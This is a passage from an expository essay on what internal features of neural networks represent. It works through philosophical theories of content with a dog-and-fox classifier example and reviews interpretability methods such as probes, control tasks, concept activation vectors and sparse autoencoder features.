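However, both responses may depend on something else, such as a pattern of pointed ears above a long muzzle. Retraining the network to ignore the pattern would then remove both responses. By Fodor's rule, the feature would be about the pattern, and responding to a fox that shows it would not be an error. The outcome could also depend on how the network is retrained, and the theory doesn't specify which method counts.

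### What training selected

Teleosemantic theories, associated especially with Millikan, add the idea of a function. A heart that fails to pump blood still has the function of pumping blood, and a state can likewise have the function of detecting flies even when a bee sets it off. In animals, natural selection supplies the function. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can supply it for networks, because training keeps the weights that reduce the loss. They doubt it matters that mutations are random and training adjustments are not, since selection and training both give a clear sense of a goal and of falling short of it.

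Suppose that the feature's activity lowers the classifier's loss by one unit on each of 10,000 training photographs of dogs, and raises it by one unit on each of 20 photographs of foxes at dusk. Training will tend to preserve the feature, because the gain is 500 times the cost. It does so because of the dogs and in spite of the foxes, so the foxes are errors even though the feature responded to them from the start. This improves on Dretske's account, which would have widened the content. Other training sets give other answers:

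| Foxes at dusk in the training set | Effect of firing on them | The 50 test foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Present, labelled "fox" | Raised the loss | Errors |
| Absent | None | Errors, if the function concerns dogs and not a dog-like outline |
| Present, labelled "dog" by mistake | Lowered the loss | Disputed |
| Present, under one label with dogs | Lowered the loss | Not errors |

The last case could arise on a farm where a camera has to sound an alarm for loose dogs at any hour, but for foxes only at dusk, before someone shuts the hens in. Training would then reward exactly the grouping "dog or fox at dusk". The case of the mislabelled foxes is harder, because the developers wanted a dog detector but the loss fell when the network's output matched the labels. One could therefore argue that the feature's function is to detect whatever the labellers would call a dog.

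Knowing the whole history doesn't settle what a state represents, either. Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, and natural selection favoured this because such things were often flies. Karen Neander takes the toad's perceptual state to represent something small, dark and moving. Nicholas Shea, discussing frogs, holds that the frog's task is to catch flies or nutritious objects, because catching them kept the habit going. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adopts Shea's approach. Neander's reasoning suggests that the classifier's feature represents a dog-like outline. A fox at dusk has that outline, so the feature is correct and the classifier makes its mistake later, in going from the outline to the answer "dog". On Shea's reasoning, the feature itself is wrong.

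How later layers use the feature can help determine what it is about. Landau and Keren stress that a state's function depends on the systems that use it as well as on its causes. If later layers combine the feature with evidence about size and tail before they produce "dog", it works as a sign of a dog-like outline. But if the feature directly raises the scores for "kennel" and "on a lead", which suit dogs but not foxes, it works as a sign of a dog.

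On a teleosemantic theory, there is less reason to say that an SAE feature is about dogs than to say that a neuron is. The classifier's training shaped the neuron to help sort photographs, whereas the SAE's training shaped its features only to rebuild activations. An SAE feature can therefore be about dogs only if its direction matches something that the classifier's training built and preserved because it helped sort photographs. Otherwise, the feature is at best about the activations it helps to rebuild.

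Donald Davidson's Swampman is a standard objection to theories of this kind. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate has no history, so on the classical theory its thoughts are about nothing, though it behaves just as the person would. The equivalent for a classifier would be a file of random numbers that happened to match its weights. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts the result for a new Swampman but thinks its states would acquire content as it learned from feedback. On this view, the random file's dog feature would not be about dogs until the file was trained further, even though it would already sort photographs as well as the original classifier.

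### Correspondence between structures

A map represents a city by mirroring the relations between its streets. Structural accounts hold that a set of internal states can represent a set of things in a similar way, if the states can be paired with the things so that relations among the states match those among the things. In a rat's hippocampus, for instance, cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other strongly, and some models of route planning use these connections to find the shortest path.

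On this kind of account, the dog feature gets its content from its position among other features. Suppose its direction has a projection of 0.7 on the direction for wolves, 0.5 on the one for foxes and 0.2 on the one for cats. That order matches how closely the animals are related. If the classifier relies on this match, a fox seen at dusk is misrepresented when its activation lands where dogs belong. But the order might equally match how similar the animals look in poor light. If the features represent that similarity instead, dogs and foxes could belong in the same place, and then there is no error. A single neuron has very little structure because its activity can only be higher or lower, so it would have to mirror something that also comes in degrees, such as how dog-like an animal looks.

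Williams emphasises that correspondences are too common to establish content by themselves. The system also has to exploit one of them. First, its processing must be sensitive to the internal relations. The neurons in a brain might differ slightly in hue, and the hues might happen to match something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Second, the system's success must depend on the match with the outside structure. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but even if the frog's brain used the distances between its activity patterns, the asteroids would have nothing to do with catching flies.

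There is some evidence that language models are sensitive to such relations. Merullo and colleagues found that adding a particular vector inside a model changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw", and that the same vector turned "China" into "Beijing", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. There is less evidence about whether these relations explain a model's success. Chen and colleagues moved the activations for city names along directions that seemed to encode latitude and longitude. Moving them away from a city's true position made two models worse at naming its country. Williams points out that the experiment did not test a rival to the real map, the statistics of how place names occur together in text. Williams proposes strengthening each correspondence separately to see which one improves performance more. For the classifier, this would mean rearranging the activations once to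 fit the kinship of animals and once to fit their appearance at dusk.

### Harding's criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding drew on several of these ideas in 2023 to propose three criteria for networks that process language. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, reproduces them. They concern a system S, a task D, a property Z and the activations h:

- **Information:** the pattern of activations h(D) bears information about Z.
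- **Use:** system S uses this information to perform task D.
- **Misrepresentation:** for an input s in D, the activation vector h(s) could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z.

In the running example, D is sorting the photographs and Z is containing a dog. Harding makes the criteria testable with probes and interventions. A successful probe for Z is evidence that the activations carry information about Z. To test whether the model uses that information, she alters the activations and checks whether performance gets worse by some chosen measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also paraphrase the third criterion as an experiment. A researcher takes information about Z from one input's activations and patches it into the activations of an input without Z. If the model predictably becomes more likely to mistake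 the second input for one with Z, the activations can misrepresent Z. For example, someone could patch the dog information into the activations for a photograph of an empty field and see whether the classifier answers "dog".

The patch produces an artificial mistake, but *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a test for mistakes that a model makes on its own. If a model follows a singular subject with a plural verb, a probe finds "plural" in the activations, and shifting them to "singular" corrects the verb, then a wrong internal value probably caused the wrong output. The same test for the dusk foxes would be to find the ones that the classifier labels as dogs, turn the feature down, and see whether the answer changes to "fox".

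Correcting a wrong answer by turning a feature down would not show that the feature means "dog". The feature might mean "dog or fox at dusk", and a later layer might wrongly treat it as "dog". Turning the feature down could correct the answer then too. Millière and Buckner accept that this check needs a theory of content to supply a standard of correctness beforehand. The patching experiment has the same limit, because the researcher decides that "dog" would be a mistake.

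### Does a representation have to be capable of error?

Yetman would drop the third criterion, and proposes four conditions that are together enough for representation. A state must carry information about something, and the system must be able to exploit that information. Exploiting it must enable the system to behave robustly towards the thing, and the state must play a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

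Harding included misrepresentation because she wanted correct representation to explain success and incorrect representation to explain failure. Yetman objects that the same representation can reliably lead to either. A visitor who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will keep getting lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that gets only the highways right. So accuracy alone does not explain how well someone does. Yetman adds that knowledge is a form of representation that cannot misrepresent, because nobody can know something false.

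The map examples are good evidence against a simple link between accuracy and success, but they don't remove the need for possible error. We can say the visitor misused an accurate map only because the map could have been inaccurate, and the driver's map does misrepresent most of the city. Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible in principle. The argument from knowledge has a similar answer. We don't call a state "knowledge" if its content is false, just as we don't call a map "accurate" if it is wrong, but this doesn't show that the underlying state could not have had false content.

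Without the possibility of error, it is also hard to rule out the wider content "dog or fox at dusk". The dog feature carries information about this whole group, and the classifier can use that information to respond robustly to it. Yetman's conditions would then be enough for the feature to represent the wider content, perhaps alongside "dog". Millière and Buckner hold that the capacity for error separates a representation from a mere causal effect. In Yetman's defence, the four conditions are meant to show that language models have representations, and Yetman stays neutral on what those represent. Chalmers suggests a sensible middle position, on which a good theory of content must allow for misrepresentation, but this requirement doesn't itself help to determine the content.

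Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a task. A map of Toronto helps with any journey in the city, so having it should explain more than one trip. This is a real drawback, but the farm camera example shows why someone might accept it. The same activity in response to a fox at dusk is a mistake if the task is to count dogs but correct if the task is to protect hens.

### When the answer lies outside the network

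Most of these accounts make content depend partly on things outside the system, a position called externalism. The best-known argument for it is Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. "Water" refers to H₂O when someone on Earth uses it and to XYZ when their twin does, although the difference is not in their heads. Likewise, two classifiers could have identical weights even if one was trained on dogs and the other on a different species that looks the same. Their features would be about different animals, but examining the weights or activations would not reveal this.

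The problem also arises in a more ordinary form for anyone who has a model's weights but not its training data. They could measure everything the dog feature does and still not know whether the dusk foxes were labelled "fox", labelled "dog" or missing from the training set. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes more generally that inspecting a system may not settle what it means if externalism is true, but adds that internal facts still matter. On a teleosemantic theory, for example, the internal facts show which states the network uses, and its history is needed to show what those states are for.

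### Models trained on text alone

The problem seems worse for a language model that has received only text. Suppose its "dog" feature fires on 950 passages about dogs and on 50 about foxes at dusk. One can ask whether the foxes are errors, and also whether the feature is about animals at all or only about words. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared such a predicament to learning a language from a dictionary, where each word leads only to more words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller later imagined a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to send convincing replies about coconuts. They argue that it has no way to connect the signals with coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, raise the same worry about the vectors inside language models.

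One answer is that a state can be about something if it carries information about that thing and if a history of selection preserved it for doing so. The information can be indirect: a language model can learn about dogs from text by people who had seen them, just as most of us know about quarks and ancient cities from what others have written. The selection condition is harder to meet, because initial training rewards a model for predicting the next token. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but that most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". Initial training would reward a model for answering "Warsaw", which correctly predicts the text but is wrong about Poland. Likewise, if writers regularly mistook foxes at dusk for dogs, initial training would reward the model for making the same mistake.

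Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Raters who reward factual accuracy favour internal states that help the model describe the world correctly. For example, a rater who knows that an animal is a fox will mark "dog" as wrong. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on prediction alone may be enough in restricted domains. Networks trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello develop internal states that track the board, and changing those states changes which moves the networks predict.

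Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning should determine whether a model has content, because it was a fairly marginal part of training and models produced impressive text without it. Grindrod also argues that a model could learn to predict an invented language whose words referred to nothing, so predicting text well can't require reference. The first point has weakened since 2024 because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note, fine-tuning has become much more central to what models can do. The second shows only that some models could predict text without any contact with the world. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model predicting the words of a physics textbook would benefit from representing some physics, and Williams agrees that a model could represent facts about the world as a step towards producing probable text, though whether a given model does so is an empirical question.

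Grindrod's solution starts with the model's words. A person can use the name "Aristotle" to refer to Aristotle because others have passed the name down, and a model trained on human writing may be part of the same practice even if it has no meaningful states of its own. This could explain how the word "dog" in a chatbot's answer refers to dogs, but it leaves open what the feature inside the model is about.

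Giving a network a camera or a robot body doesn't automatically settle what its internal states are about. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a network that receives images might represent only patterns of pixels unless its training selected for something further, so the image classifier has no guaranteed advantage over the text model. They also warn that what a network represents may not match human concepts. The dog feature could track a grouping that was useful in training but that we have no word for. Both "dog" and "dog or fox at dusk" would then be approximations.

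### Content that depends only on the inside

Chalmers thinks interpretability researchers can accommodate externalism by including facts about the environment when they have them. When they don't, they can use narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. The person on Earth and their twin share the narrow content of "water", which one might roughly express as "the clear liquid around here". Chalmers argues that descriptions like this are usually enough to explain what a system does.

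For the dog feature, the fallback works only as well as the description. If the feature's connections inside the network concern only appearance, its narrow content might be "animal with pointed ears and a long muzzle", which fits the foxes. If the feature also makes the network predict barking, a collar and an owner nearby, the description would be closer to "the barking animal that people around here keep", and responding to the foxes would be an error. A researcher could investigate those predictions without seeing the training data. The narrow content doesn't specify which species, if any, the description picks out.

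## Labelled examples: probes and concept vectors

The most direct way to look for a concept in a network is to choose the concept, label examples of it, and search the activations for something that matches the labels. A match meets Harding's first criterion, which concerns information. It takes more work to show that the network has a state for the labelled property rather than for something that merely accompanies it.

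### Training a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the standard design, which goes roughly like this:

1. Choose a property, such as whether a word is a noun, and label examples for it.
2. Run the finished model on the examples and record its activations at one layer. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.
3. Set some of the examples aside.
4. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the labels of the rest from their activations.
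5. Measure how well the probe predicts the labels of the examples set aside.

The simplest common probe is logistic regression:

probability that the property is present = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a learned direction, b is a learned offset, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A linear probe therefore also provides a candidate feature, the direction w. Other probes are small neural networks with one or two layers, which can learn more complicated rules.

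The third step is easy to get wrong. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) trained a probe to identify which of nine sentences the researchers had injected into a model's activations. For one set of experiments, they kept all trials that used the same passage on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, the probe might have scored well by recognising passages from its training data.

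A probe's score, such as Belinkov's example of 87.8%, means little without a comparison. Researchers therefore also report scores from always guessing the most common label, probing simpler word vectors, or probing an untrained copy of the network.

### Matching single units to parts of images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did without a trained classifier and asked whether single units in image networks already match human concepts. They assembled images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, colours and so on, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations. They then compared the regions above the threshold with the regions people had labelled:

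overlap = area in both regions / area in either region

A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 0.04, which is a low threshold. If the unit marks 100 pixels, people have labelled 100, and the two regions share 8, the overlap is 8/192, or about 0.042. The unit counts as a detector even though 92% of the area it marks lies outside the labelled region.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds the numbers unimpressive. Even the best examples that Bau and colleagues show reach an overlap of only about 0.3. In the network with the most interpretable units, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while as many as 37 units matched "airplane". The method itself partly explains the low overlaps. If a concept fills 10% of the image area and a unit may fire on only 0.5% of that area, the overlap can't exceed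 0.05, even if the unit never fires outside the concept. A low score may therefore mean that a unit fires outside the concept, or that it fires on only a small part of it.

A second experiment by Bau and colleagues is more persuasive. They mixed the 256 units of a layer with a random rotation, which loses no information, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. If interpretable concepts lay along most directions, the rotation should have made little difference, so the original units have some special alignment with human concepts.

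However, the method can only choose from its list of labels. Räz points out that a unit tracking something missing from the list may still receive the best label available.

### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users define a concept with their own examples, in some cases as few as 30 pictures. To study stripes, a user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from the network's activations at one layer. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

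Next, the user takes pictures of zebras and calculates, for each one, whether a tiny step along the vector would raise the network's score for "zebra". The result is the share of pictures for which it would, so 80 pictures out of 100 gives 0.8. This goes a little further than an ordinary probe because it measures how the network's output responds, though only to very small changes.

Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different batches of random pictures. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the average result differs from 0.5, because a meaningless direction should raise the zebra score about as often as it lowers it. Red for fire engines and stripes for zebras were among the concepts that passed.

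The test rules out accidental directions but not misnamed ones. In Freiesleben's example, basketballs are the only orange objects in a set of pictures. The vector could then stand for orange, and it would pass the test as easily as a vector for basketballs, because new random pictures don't separate the two. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO". The top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector reflected business clothes. One remedy is their relative version of the method, which replaces the random pictures with a chosen contrast, such as dotted and meshed textures for stripes. For basketballs, the contrast would be other orange things. This only works for alternatives that someone has thought of.

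### When the probe does the work

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to assign each word in a text one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. If "cat" happened to draw "verb", it was a verb in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They called the gap between the two scores selectivity:

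selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes were almost equally accurate on the real labels. But the one with 1,000 hidden units did nearly as well on labels that had nothing to do with grammar, so its 97.3% is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. On another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe of the same kind did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with the real ones (92.3%).

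Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse the result. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer simply because words are easier to tell apart there.

The control task has also drawn objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. This makes the control task an odd comparison for a task that depends on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new type of probe that reached 74.48% on random labels. Judged by selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison,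 but the paper's other results suggested the opposite. A probe can do well on random labels partly because the network makes words easy to identify, but selectivity attributes that success to the probe alone. Selectivity is therefore safer to use as a warning about a particular pairing of probe and layer than as a measure of what the layer represents.

### Measuring effort and subtracting a baseline

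Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine that two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If the probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when p is 0.99. The sender also has to transmit the probe:

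description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels, given the probe

Memorising thousands of arbitrary labels takes a complicated probe, which makes the description longer. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the description length was 267 kilobits for the random labels and 163 for the real ones, so the real labels were easier to extract from the activations. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of them, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

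The baseline can mislead too. Suppose that in a text of 100 words, 90 can only be one part of speech and 10 could be a noun or a verb. A probe that sees only which word it is gets the 90 right and guesses half of the rest, for a total of 95. Now suppose that some layer encodes only the part of speech of the 10 ambiguous words. A probe on that layer has to guess at the other 90 and does far worse than the baseline, although the layer contains exactly what the baseline lacks. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving one probe both sources at once and subtracting the score of a probe that has only the baseline:

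score with word and layer − score with word alone = 100 − 95 = 5

In RoBERTa, another early language model, conditional probing showed that part-of-speech information that depends on context lasted into much deeper layers, and only the information supplied by the word itself was fading. The usual comparison had suggested that part-of-speech information in general faded in the later layers.

### What probing studies check now

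Researchers still use control tasks and selectivity. Barez and colleagues present both in their 2026 survey, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the 2019 method almost unchanged. Belinkov had noted that it was unclear how to extend the idea beyond single words. More recent studies do so by building the control around whichever shortcut seems most likely.

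*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when patched into another run. The likely shortcut is position, because states from early in the reasoning help more often. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can't beat it by using position alone. All 50 of the main probes beat the second control.

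*Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. It requires both a control with random labels and the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of questions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses another model as its control. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter model predicted which prompts would derail a response, with a peak balanced accuracy of 0.866, and from the middle layers onwards it beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels. But the same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a much smaller model that had never produced those responses. Much of the signal was therefore in the prompts themselves, because those that derailed responses were more ambiguous. Only the remaining 14 or so points could reflect something particular to the larger model.

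Some studies also test the probe on data unlike its training set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this because earlier probes for truth had failed on simple negations. A probe that has learned to respond to familiar pairings of words might classify both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this error, because the probe has found a real pattern in the activations that has been given the wrong name.

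A probe's failure is harder to interpret. *Excess Separability* notes that a linear probe finding nothing shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at the point where the researchers looked. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore repeats one of its analyses with a nonlinear probe, which finds nothing more in the cases where the linear one did badly.

### Rare concepts

Probing datasets often contain similar numbers of examples with and without the concept, but most concepts are rare in ordinary use. Suppose that a concept is present in 1 of every 1,000 inputs. A probe for it has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it fires on 95% of the inputs where the concept is present, and it also fires on 2% of the others. For 100,000 inputs:

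Concept present: 100 inputs, and the probe fires on 95

Concept absent: 99,900 inputs, and the probe fires on 1,998

Specificity = 95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

Specificity here means the share of firings on which the concept is present, which statisticians call precision. (In medicine, specificity is the share of negative cases that a test correctly leaves alone, which would be 98% for this probe.) On the realistic mixture, where the concept is present in 0.1% of cases, more than 95% of the probe's firings are false, so its specificity is below 5%. On a balanced test set, the same probe would have a specificity of about 98% and an accuracy of 96.5%. Accuracy on the realistic mixture does not reveal the problem either. The probe is right about 98% of the time, but a probe that never fires would be right 99.9% of the time. For half of the probe's firings to be correct, its false alarm rate would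 have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%.

This matters for the label as well as for monitoring. Someone who looked at a random sample of the inputs on which this probe fires would see almost no examples of the concept, and would have little reason to name the probe after it.

### Three strengths of match

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a human concept as a set of data points and an SAE feature as the set of points that activate it. They then define three ways for the sets to match, each stricter than the one before. The dog feature from the discussion of content illustrates them:

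| Match | Condition | The dog feature |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Fires on every example of the concept | Fires on every dog, and perhaps on foxes too |
| Separation | Also fires on nothing else in the data | Fires on every dog, and on no fox in the photographs tested |
| Approximation | Fits the concept across the whole activation space, within a set margin of error | Would also stay silent on foxes unlike any in the photographs |

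Detection alone is easy to achieve, because a feature that fires on everything detects every concept. Detection requires perfect sensitivity, and separation also requires perfect specificity. But whether a feature separates a concept depends on the test data. If the test photographs include no foxes at dusk, a feature could separate dogs perfectly and still fire on a fox at dusk.

The definitions also let several features represent a concept together, by counting only the inputs on which all of them fire. In one artificial test, other groups of points surrounded the target concept. The best single feature had an F1 score of 0.405, where F1 combines sensitivity and specificity and 1 is perfect. Seven features together scored 0.887. Each of the seven also fired on points outside the concept, but they did not all fire on the same ones. A feature that looks polysemantic by itself may therefore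 be part of a more precise representation.

Zhang and colleagues then examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using the first letters of words as concepts. For each letter, they took the narrowest feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The feature's firings roughly matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to track something like "b near the start". A written rule describing this feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 score of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so the rule matched the feature much less well than the sample suggested. The result shows that a feature can come close to a human concept without matching it, though the model could still represent first letters well across several features.

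### Probes on SAE features

If SAE features are close to a model's own concepts, a handful of them should make a good probe, especially when labelled examples are scarce. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets, whose tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each dataset, they ran the prompts through Gemma-2-9B and picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They trained a logistic regression on those features and compared it with five standard methods, most of which used the activations directly.

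With so many methods and datasets, an SAE probe was bound to win sometimes by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the best method for each dataset on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. Including them brought no meaningful improvement when training examples were few, when one class was rarer, or when some labels were wrong. The rarest class they tried made up 5% of the examples. At that rate, the probe in the example above would have a specificity of 71%, so the study provides little evidence about the much rarer concepts that a monitor might look for.

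SAE probes often did worse than plain ones when the test data differed from the training data. One task was to tell whether a text contained the phrase "living room". The best-fitting feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English (AUC is the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing). When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase. The feature was tied to the English words, so the label "mentions of living rooms", which had seemed accurate, was too broad.

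The result also depends a lot on the baseline. SAE probes that used only the last token of each text beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the SAE probes use every token raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the standard methods could use every token too. In the title of a post on the forum LessWrong, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels originally said that SAE probing was good for "Absolutely something!", but they changed the title when better baselines removed the advantage.

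SAE features could still be concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the model's true units might give a probe only a mild advantage, since a plain linear probe can find any direction it needs. They also found that many labels in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences were wrong, and that a single feature classified the mislabelled sentences considerably more accurately than a plain probe trained on the faulty labels. But counting the features as the model's concepts requires evidence other than their usefulness for sorting labelled examples.

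### Properties that people have no word for

Every method so far starts from a concept that people already have. Freiesleben objects that a network may predict well using properties that match no human concept. A network that tells sweaters from shoes could use shape or other cues that people notice, such as shoelaces. It could also use an accident of the dataset, such as the background, or a fine texture that is typical of sweaters and reliably predicts them but that nobody pays attention to.

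Adversarial examples are evidence that networks use properties of this last kind. Adding imperceptible noise to a picture of a panda made one classifier call it a gibbon, so the classifier must have been relying on something that people don't. Freiesleben cites 2019 work in which Ilyas and colleagues found that such properties can reliably indicate the right answer in ordinary images. The success of transfer learning, where developers reuse parts of one network for a different task, also suggests that networks learn general properties and not just accidents of one dataset, but it doesn't show that those properties are the ones people use.

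Concept activation vectors and ordinary probes can't search for a property that people don't already recognize, because someone must first collect examples of it. Freiesleben speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful concepts that people don't use than ones they do. Adversarial examples make it risky to treat a list of successful probes as an inventory of what a network represents, though they don't show how many of these unused concepts there are.

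Accounts differ on whether such a property could be a concept. Räz's account excludes anything that people cannot understand. Fodor's requirement that concepts be public is easier to meet, because it would be enough for another network to share the concept.

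## Recognising the same thing across different inputs

A concept of the Golden Gate Bridge should apply to the bridge whether someone names it, describes it, photographs it or mentions it in Russian, and it should not apply to other bridges. Researchers can test a candidate feature against this standard by varying how a thing appears and checking whether the feature still fires. SAE features need this test more than probes do, because nobody chose in advance what an SAE feature would stand for, and its label is a guess based on a few examples. Passing the test would not be enough to meet Millikan's standard, which also requires the model to carry over what it has learned about the bridge from one kind of input to another.

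### Testing one feature on varied inputs

In their 2023 study of a small language model, Bricken and colleagues split the test into specificity (is the thing present when the feature fires?) and sensitivity (does the feature fire when the thing is present?). Suppose a researcher tests a feature labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" on 700 inputs, 100 of each kind:

| Input | Bridge present? | Times the feature fires |
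|---|---|---|
| English text that names the bridge | Yes | 98 |
| Russian text that names the bridge | Yes | 91 |
| Photograph of the bridge | Yes | 84 |
| English text that describes the bridge without naming it | Yes | 35 |
| Text about another suspension bridge | No | 40 |
| Text about San Francisco that leaves out the bridge | No | 6 |
| Text about a golden gate in a garden | No | 4 |

Sensitivity = (98 + 91 + 84 + 35) / 400 = 77%

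Specificity = 308 / (308 + 40 + 6 + 4) = 86%

The rows are more informative than the totals. The feature fires on Russian text and photographs but hardly ever on a garden gate, so it isn't just tracking the English words. However, it misses most descriptions that don't name the bridge, and it fires on two in five texts about other suspension bridges. The totals also depend on which inputs were chosen. With 300 texts about other suspension bridges instead of 100, the same feature would fire on 120 of them at the same rate, and its specificity would drop to 70%.

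### The Arabic-script feature of 2023

It is often hard to say whether a concept is present in a text, so Bricken and colleagues began with things a simple rule can recognise, such as Arabic script, Hebrew script and DNA sequences. For Arabic, the rule scored each token by how much more likely it was in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole. Only 0.13% of training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which one SAE feature was active, more than 600 times the share expected if the feature fired at random. The share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. The feature also fired on Farsi and Urdu, so it tracked the script rather than the Arabic language.

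The feature missed some Arabic text. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another Arabic-script feature fired on exactly those instances. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature typically fired only on the second, while a third feature fired on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activity and the rule was 0.74, which is high but still allows many such exceptions.

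An imperfect score can mean that a feature detects a concept better than the rule used to test it. A DNA feature had a correlation of 0.8 with its rule, but the rule missed DNA sequences that contained spaces or punctuation, and the feature detected them.

Bricken and colleagues also checked the feature's effects. When they set it to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters and slightly better at predicting punctuation that other scripts share. When they held it at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, the output changed in line with the label. No single neuron behaved like this feature, and the closest responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

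These are good results for easy cases. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had picked features that were simple to check, and that a rule for something like text about fantasy games would be much harder to write.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature of 2024

No list of characters identifies the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues tested the specificity of their bridge feature by having another model rate the passages that activated it. To test its sensitivity, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek, Korean and Vietnamese, and removed any English in brackets. The feature fired strongly on every sentence and had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text.

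This is strong evidence that the feature detects more than the English name. It is weaker evidence of sensitivity in general, because the first sentence of an encyclopedia article is an exceptionally clear example. Templeton and colleagues said they had struggled to measure sensitivity rigorously. Generating texts about a concept without bias is hard, and a feature may represent something narrower than its label and so miss texts chosen to fit the label.

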